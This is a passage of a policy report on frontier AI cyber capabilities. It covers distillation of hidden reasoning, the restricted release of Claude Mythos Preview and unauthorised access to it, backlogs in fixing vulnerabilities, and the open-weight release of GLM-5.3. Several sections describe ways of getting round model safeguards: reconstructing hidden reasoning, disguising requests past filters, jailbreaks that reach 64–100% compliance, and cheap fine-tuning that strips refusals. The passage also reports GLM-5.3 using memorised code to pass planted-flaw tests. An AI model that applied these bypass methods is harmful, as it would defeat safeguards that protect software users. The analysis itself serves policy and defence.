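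At the strongest setting the damage lasted, but only because the teacher model had lost 86 percent of its performance. No company could sell such a model, and Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 percent loss would be too much.

They also tested the defence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use, which is showing a summary in place of the reasoning. A weak model can use the summary and the final answer to fill in plausible missing steps. The rebuilt reasoning only has to be about as useful for training as the original, not identical to it. They compared the two in an experiment with open models, using a student with 3 billion parameters. They report that after reinforcement learning, students gained about as much from rebuilt reasoning as from full reasoning. They also tried the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini model, and informed the three companies, which approved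 publication.

If this holds for larger models, the reductions Anthropic and OpenAI report matter less than they seem to, because both companies measure the loss of exact reasoning, which a distiller could do without. OpenAI's experiment seems to contradict this, since students trained on exact reasoning still did better than those trained on summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI reportedly used the summaries as they were, whereas Javaheri and colleagues first expanded theirs into full reasoning. The two experiments also covered different skills, and more reinforcement learning might have closed the gap OpenAI found.

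For now, hiding a model's reasoning probably slows distillation and makes it more expensive without preventing it. The evidence that this defence fails comes from small student models and mathematics problems with checkable answers, while the evidence that it works comes from companies testing their own products. An independent test of whether reconstructed reasoning can teach a large model cybersecurity skills would be more informative.

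Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in defences that work on batches of requests than in altering each answer. A developer that leaves steps out of a mathematical proof to frustrate a distiller also frustrates a researcher who asked for the same proof. Their point also applies to grading, because a laboratory that uses Claude to mark its own model's work needs only the marks, which any paying customer receives.

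### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI called distillation the "critical core" of how Chinese laboratories develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies named six companies and traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that they also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the more modest claim that distillation is "part of the reason" for the laboratories' rapid progress.

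Others doubt that anyone has shown this. In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to AI models.

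The argument began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched leading American models in early 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their hidden reasoning. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts the accusation and suggests that Google hid the reasoning of its Gemini models for fear of the same thing. Javaheri and colleagues describe the early allegations against DeepSeek as rebutted, but note that they have since resurfaced. One of the two sources they cite for the rebuttal is a paper by DeepSeek researchers.

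The dispute persists partly because the two sides have different evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI can see the requests arriving at their servers, so they are well placed to say that somebody collected millions of answers. They cannot see how a rival used those answers or how good its model would have been without them. The accused laboratories could train a model without the answers and compare the two, but they have no reason to do this or publish the result.

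The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues give each side some support. Student models gained more accuracy from reinforcement learning than from distillation, which fits the view that Chinese laboratories owe much of their success to their own skill. But the best students were trained with both, and distillation made the later reinforcement learning more productive by bringing harder problems within reach. A laboratory that is already good at reinforcement learning may therefore gain the most from a rival's answers. A company without the staff and computing power to build on that data would gain much less.

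CNAS adds that the effects may accumulate. A laboratory keeps what its model learned from each generation of American models, and as AI begins to speed up AI research, a better model helps build the next one. MiniMax says its M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training. If the effects do accumulate, distillation could shorten a laboratory's delay by more than the time it saves on a single model, though nobody has measured that either.

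Anthropic and OpenAI have a lot to gain if their accusations are believed. Moonshot and others compete with Claude and ChatGPT by offering free or cheap models that are good enough for many customers. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips to China, and it argues that distillation explains Chinese progress that would otherwise suggest the controls are failing. OpenAI called for new legislation and stricter export controls in the same November post that described its defences. Both companies had already pressed the US government to act, and officials threatened Chinese companies with sanctions.

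Distillers are paying customers, however, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. A company is unlikely to do that over a threat it invented. It is reasonable to accept that large campaigns took place, but to be much more cautious about claims that they explain how Chinese laboratories keep up.

Anthropic's most important claim for staged release, made in October, is that the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that the general pace of AI progress had already suggested that Mythos Preview's abilities would spread to many other models. Distillation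 may have made this happen sooner, but how much sooner is unknown.

It also matters which models Zhipu copied. If it learned from models already on general sale, restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners could not have prevented the copying, however well those partners protected their accounts. Better defences around the models on sale might have slowed Zhipu down. If it obtained answers from Mythos Preview itself, the restriction failed, and Anthropic would have to admit fewer partners or monitor them more closely next time.

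## Claude Mythos Preview and giving defenders a head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them, so Anthropic gave it first to organisations that maintain such software. Anthropic also publishes running counts of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, which lets outsiders measure at least part of what defenders did with their head start.

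### What the model could do in April

Earlier Claude models could often find flaws but could hardly ever write exploits for them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and that its maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181.

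Carlini and colleagues also tried both models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 got no higher than grade 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, meaning full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs.

Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and separate copies then started on the most promising files. Another copy read their reports and threw out the trivial ones.

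In this way Mythos Preview found a flaw that experts had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. All 1,000 runs on OpenBSD together cost just under $20,000, which is still cheap for such a flaw, and they also turned up several dozen other findings.

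Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. This result probably matters most for the decision to restrict the model, because people who could never have written such an attack might now get one by asking.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. If so, other companies' models were likely to gain them as they improved, so Anthropic could expect only a temporary lead.

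Outside assessments mostly support Anthropic's account. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the institute did not find the model reliable at attacking well-defended networks on its own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

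In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) flatly denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws. Even if he is right, that would not undermine the case for holding it back. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. A model that only found flaws would have been much less dangerous to sell.

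### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Anthropic named the restricted stage Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), lists eleven launch partners. They include three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services) and two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are Apple, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

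Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose software many people depend on. This makes sense for a short head start, because one fix to an operating system protects everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic did not name all the members, so outsiders could not check how consistently it had applied this principle.

Anthropic set no end date for the restricted stage. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to sell models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try the new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. The restricted stage therefore served both purposes OpenAI had in 2019, since Anthropic was learning how to make a general release safer while defenders repaired their software.

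Simon Willison, a programmer with no part in the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before shipping software. They worry about the period before then, when the world still runs on software that nobody has checked with such a model.

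### Unauthorised users on the first day

A small group began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises the report. The group's members use a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models. They got in through an outside contractor's systems, apparently with help from someone who worked for one.

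The group used the model regularly and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group still had access when the story appeared (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*), so the access had lasted two weeks. The group said it used the model for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks by the group.

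Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's core systems.

These people could use the model, but nobody has reported that they obtained a copy. The weights stayed on servers where Anthropic or its suppliers could end the group's access. The group is also unlikely to have distilled the model, since MiniMax's campaign to distill Claude took more than 13 million exchanges, far more than a handful of people building websites would produce in two weeks.

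However, an intruder can do harm without a copy of the model. Anthropic's untrained engineers got an exploit overnight, and this group had fourteen nights. If its members had wanted exploits, they could have saved them and kept using them after losing access, until somebody fixed the flaws. The restriction failed against this group from the first day, and the harm was apparently small because of what its members wanted to do. Their purpose is known mainly from their own account, since a live demonstration proves little beyond access.

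David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had approved only about 50 organisations, but thousands of people at those organisations probably had access. As with LLaMA in 2023, the risk of a leak depends more on how many people have access than on how many recipients were approved. Lindner also thought China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had done it.

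### From a finding to an installed fix

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first weeks. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms that it is real, reports it to the people responsible for the code, writes and releases a fix, and gets users to install it.

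The partners' progress through these steps is mostly not public, because they repair their own products and need not say how they found each flaw. But some examples are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and The Next Web reported that Oracle had switched from quarterly to monthly patches.

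Much more information is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Its dashboard counts flaws of every severity at each step (Anthropic, 2026).

| Step | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models identify a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainers | 5,087 |
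| The maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 |
| Users install the fix | no figure |

Checking is slow because a person has to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. Six outside firms do this for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed about 17 percent of the candidates and confirmed 94 percent of those. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the rest, which may be of lower quality because the firms prioritize the most severe findings. The confirmed flaws also include some that had already been reported and some that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

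There is also a backlog in reporting. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through the outside firms, so about 4,100 confirmed flaws had not reached maintainers through those firms. Some were probably duplicates, and Anthropic concedes that it had not reported many others because it lacked the capacity. It sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

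This gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers, many of them volunteers, to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a common program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34. Nineteen weren't security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. One project is a small sample, but most of these reports took up Stenberg's time and gave his users little or no protection.

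Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German AI news site, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic's contractors agreed with Claude far more often in April, giving exactly the same rating to 89 percent of 198 reports. Maintainers may be better at judging whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice. If nearly every report is marked urgent, the ratings no longer help maintainers decide what to fix first.

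Fixing a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average in May, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly so they could keep up. Users must then install the patch. Anthropic has no count of how many do, and it warns that a released patch may not have been widely installed.

### The argument over 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck gave the harshest assessment of these results after going through Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

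The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. As KIberblick points out, Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including some who never answered the report. Garrity's own work also suggests that the ledger is out of date. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he lists 442 published flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and this may explain the paper's tone, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

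Garrity's broader complaint holds up better. Even 629 fixes are only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The share is low partly because Anthropic added 63 percent of the ledger's entries after 8 September, but it marked only 15 more flaws as fixed in the eight weeks after that date.

Schneier found something "fishy" about the data in the spring and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them while the flaws remain unfixed. It tries to make up for the secrecy by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the text. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it hasn't changed. The hash proves that Anthropic had written the text by a certain date, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

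Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws on Garrity's list. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that the restricted stage worked, because most of these flaws became public only after a fix existed. The list excludes the thousands of flaws that are still secret.

### More time or faster repairs

The open-source figures show that a longer restricted stage would achieve little by itself. The Decoder (2026) reported that maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws by 22 May. By 2 November they had patched 629, an increase of about 23 a week. Over the same period, the Claude models identified about 640 new candidates a week.

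At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that were still open, although some of these will turn out to be false alarms. Three more months of restricted access would allow about 300 more fixes. Finding flaws faster wouldn't increase that number, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. If they could fix flaws twice as fast, they would do six months' work in three, and users would be safe sooner.

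Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's own programs, patched over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks, or about 700 a week, some thirty times the open-source rate. Anthropic says this is because these companies don't have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The flaws may also have been easier to fix.

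Those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Without early access to Mythos Preview, they had still found more flaws than they had repaired. For organisations like these, the most valuable part of the head start may have been the warning, which gave them a reason to start looking for flaws.

Anthropic has tried several ways to speed up repairs in open-source projects. It includes a proposed patch with each report where possible, and its disclosure policy commits it to agreeing on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. Since October, maintainers can also request a free scan of their code and sort through the results themselves. This suits projects that have enough people to do the sorting, but Stenberg's experience suggests it can add work for projects that don't.

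In November Anthropic also decided to keep flaws secret for a shorter time. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it made the change because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it is seeing more such rediscoveries. The duplicates in its ledger are consistent with this.

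Shorter deadlines are hard on the maintainers who asked for more time in May, because a volunteer can't put more staff on repairs the way a company can. Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is difficult to update, such as the systems that run power plants and other infrastructure. The new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, so they don't cover many of the reports that maintainers now receive in bulk.

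Some maintainers have given up on secrecy for lesser flaws. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. Defenders get no head start on those flaws, but the project's few maintainers have more time for the dangerous ones.

### Comparable models and general release

Other companies soon offered similar models. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, also for selected users, about a week after Anthropic's announcement. On 30 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5-Cyber would start going out to selected defenders, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). By 22 May The Decoder thought that models as skilled as Mythos Preview, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were probably already widely available. If that is right, Glasswing's members had a lead of about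 six weeks at most over other companies' ordinary customers.

Anthropic made its own general release on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to members of Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). When someone asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system passes the question to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*).

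This arrangement lets a company sell most of what a model can do without waiting for defenders to finish their repairs. The restricted stage ended in June for writing, research and ordinary programming, but continued for attacks on software. Anthropic could also watch how the safeguards performed in public use and tighten them if needed.

It depends heavily on the filter, however. The model behind Fable 5 can still write exploits, so anyone who disguises a request well enough may get one. Ordinary programmers also lose out when the filter misclassifies a harmless security question as an attack and sends it to a weaker model.

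The filter may be even less effective against distillation. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview's skill at attacks had grown out of its general skill at programming. If a student model develops in the same way, a rival could train one on millions of harmless programming answers from Fable 5, none of which would trip a cybersecurity filter, and the model would get better at attacks too. Nobody has published a test of this, but it is a reason to think that general release of the public half also starts to weaken the restriction on the other half.

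### Sorting users by identity

Both companies have moved towards deciding who can use a capability rather than when to release it to everyone. Four months before Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described plans for a "trusted access program" in which people who work on defence could qualify for different levels of access. OpenAI's models had just improved from 27 to 76 percent in three months on practice hacking exercises, and the company was preparing for every new model to be capable of serious attacks.

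GPT-5.5-Cyber and the later GPT-5.6-Cyber follow this approach. Security researchers who prove who they are and what they do get a model that refuses fewer requests than the public one. OpenAI has since made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that it beat Mythos 5 on important tests.

If a company restricts a model until a set date, the restriction ends for attackers and defenders on the same day. If the company instead grants access by identity, the restriction can last until someone else offers the same capability, and defenders who were too small or too late for the first group can still apply. The company also has a record of who asked for what, which helps it investigate misuse.

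Vetting takes a lot of work, though, and gets harder with scale. A company that can know 50 partners fairly well cannot do the same for 50,000 security workers, any of whom could lend out an account or have it stolen. The Discord group got in even though the programme had only about 50 member organisations. OpenAI says that vetted access alone is not enough and that it also needs monitoring and other safeguards.

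Neither kind of restriction affects another developer's models. Once anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.3, which rivals Mythos Preview, the people OpenAI and Anthropic had turned away could use that model instead.

Anthropic has adopted much of OpenAI's approach. In June it expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. On 6 October it opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Its strongest models are now available to successful applicants as well as those it invited. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes this as letting vetted professionals test the models with fewer safeguards.

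### Small teams and public agencies

Critics object that the restricted stage favoured large companies, which already had the best security teams. Small firms got nothing directly in April, and Lindner expected them to suffer most from attacks that use AI. Some public agencies were left out too. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reported that CISA, the American agency that tells hospitals and power companies what to patch, had no access to Mythos Preview, even though the National Security Agency was already using it. It is hard to defend giving such a model to an intelligence agency before CISA.

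Anthropic's main reply is that its partners' work protects many people who have no access to Mythos Preview. A dentist's office does not need the model if Microsoft and Google use it to repair the software the office runs. This argument works well for common products that update themselves, but poorly for a city government with custom programs that no partner will examine, or for a clinic that installs updates months late.

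A larger group would also have leaked more easily, as Lindner himself said, although he worried about small companies. Anthropic has since found a way to help more people without giving them the model. From August, customers of Claude Security could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive only a list of the flaws it found, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives customers much less to steal or misuse. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

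Slow repairs weaken the objection in one respect. A small team that got Mythos Preview in April would probably have found more flaws than it could fix, as many open-source projects did. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts had the same reservation about the wider access in October. Such teams may gain more from someone who can check reports and write patches than from another tool for finding flaws.

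CISA's case is different because much of its job is to plan and set priorities. For that, it needed to know what the model could do and roughly how many urgent patches were coming, which Anthropic could have told it in a briefing. But an open-source security researcher who spoke to Axios uses the strongest models himself to see how attacks are changing, and he feared that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what comes next. People like him prepare partly by using the model, so a list of someone else's findings does not replace early access.

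## GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay before open weights

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) introduced GLM-5.3, a programming model that came close to Anthropic's restricted models on some security tests. Subscribers could use it on Z.ai's servers the same day. Z.ai promised to publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

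Z.ai was due to release the weights around 28 August, and some accounts give that date, but the article *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT company noze, gives 25 August. The weights therefore stayed private for 11 or 14 days.

GLM-5.3 was in general release from the first day, since any paying customer could use it. Z.ai delayed only publishing the weights, which it could not undo.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

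GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai changed only the later training, in which the model attempts practical tasks and learns from its successes. Some tasks rewarded finding security flaws, so Z.ai expected the model to improve at that. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's skill at exploiting flaws grew more than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, likewise says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Anthropic alleges that distillation from American models also contributed.

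| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

These are Z.ai's figures. Its model card lists the last column under Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but Baptista and Chen give the same numbers for Mythos 5 itself.

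In CyberGym, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains, a model gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. This is easier than finding flaws, which the test is often said to measure. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77 and 85 percent, so the test no longer separates the strongest models, and GLM-5.3's tiny lead over Mythos 5 means little.

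ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for each of 16 steps between a first crash and full control. Z.ai pooled three runs on each flaw. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 percent is the average share of credit it earned, not the share of flaws for which it wrote complete exploits.

GLM-5.3 probably trails Mythos 5 on this test because an exploit requires many steps in a row, and one failure can ruin it. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about 60 percent of its attempts, while a model that is right 85 percent of the time will finish about 20 percent. Two models can be about equally good at causing crashes and still differ greatly at building exploits.

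When Anthropic ran ExploitBench itself, it counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 percent and Mythos Preview at 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives these figures in its summary of Anthropic's report. GLM-5.3 had therefore nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, but was still well behind the model Anthropic released in June. The US government estimated the lag at about four months.

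An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This test is stronger evidence of danger than any of the benchmark scores, because the model found new flaws and built a working exploit.

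The security research company Irregular tested the published weights on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring a series of steps that depended on earlier ones. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

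Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorized in training, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by spotting the change, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Tests with planted flaws may therefore overstate a model's ability to find real ones.

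### Two weeks of safeguards

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. It wanted these safeguards to stop attacks but still allow bug fixing, cybersecurity teaching and authorized security testing. At first, only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. OpenAI and Anthropic sort their users in a similar way.

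Most of this work could not protect the model once its weights were open. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can publish screening and monitoring tools with the weights, but users can easily disable them. Checking users' identities also achieves little once anyone can download the model. Improvements to the trained refusals therefore mattered most for the open release, because only the refusals are part of the weights.

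Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the refusals improved. The model card explains Z.ai's benchmark methods in unusual detail, but it gives no results from the safety evaluation.

### How many flaws were fixed in time

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it announced that its models had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some were about 40 years old. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai counted 1,097 of the flaws as more serious. SC Media describes these as medium to high severity, while noze describes them as high or critical.

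Z.ai had help from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of the flaws, or 56 percent. noze therefore attributes the total to a disclosure programme rather than to a model. This seems right, because the figures do not separate the model's work from that of the experts using it.

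On 18 August, about a week before the weights came out, Z.ai's public register listed 53 of the flaws (about 2 percent) as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo. The number fixed before the weights came out is unknown, since a vendor can release a patch while the finder keeps the details secret.

Vendors had probably not fixed most of them. Open-source maintainers have been fixing about 23 Anthropic-reported flaws a week, which would come to 46 in two weeks. Z.ai's partners may have reported some flaws well before August, and companies usually repair their own products faster than volunteers do. But even at ten times that pace, about 1,900 flaws would still have been open.

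Publishing the weights made the embargo on those flaws less useful. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could use it to search the same 269 projects and might find the same flaws. They would have to sort through many useless results, as defenders do. In CyberGym's trial of earlier AI models, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed new flaws. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw, so defenders have to deal with them all.

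### Release day

People could download GLM-5.3 from the hosting site Hugging Face without applying for access. The licence lets them use, modify, redistribute and sell it, much like the MIT licence common in open-source software. Z.ai's one added condition is that companies that sell access to AI models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must pass its security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but the licence is unlikely to deter criminals.

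The full model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each, far too much for an ordinary computer. Other developers quickly made smaller versions by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. At four bits per parameter, the file is under 400 gigabytes. By 2 September people had downloaded one set of quantised versions more than 74,000 times, and the model card now links to 37 quantised versions. Running even these at a useful speed takes expensive hardware, but anyone can rent it.

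Z.ai also published GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters, under the ordinary MIT licence. It had 441,000 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,000 for the full model. In Anthropic's tests, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits with 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing. This would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

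Z.ai apparently released Flash's weights before the full model's, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Flash's were out and the full model's were still to come. If so, part of what Z.ai was holding back was already available. I think a developer that delays its largest model for safety reasons should test the smaller one just as carefully before releasing it.

### How well the safeguards held

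GLM-5.3 refuses when openly asked to attack critical infrastructure. In September, Anthropic tried three simple ways of getting around this refusal, running each one 50 times against simulated targets.

| What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user's access | 64% | Refused |
| More control over how the model runs | 92% | Anthropic's service does not allow this |
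| The weights | 100% | Anthropic does not publish them |

Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk notes that Z.ai had spent two weeks on safeguards. Both can be true, because refusals that work against direct requests may fail when someone makes a small effort to avoid them.

Only the first row directly compares how well the two companies' models refuse. Claude did better on that row, which suggests that Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 more thoroughly. The other rows mainly show the difference between a closed model and an open one. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, people could try the same methods on it, and nobody has shown that Claude would resist them.

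Changing the weights was also cheap. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to produce a version that refused only 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent. The altered model answered science questions as well as the original. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Few attackers would need to pay that, because others had posted altered versions online within days of the release.

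Irregular did not need any of these methods. GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 attack scenarios.

### No documented attacks so far

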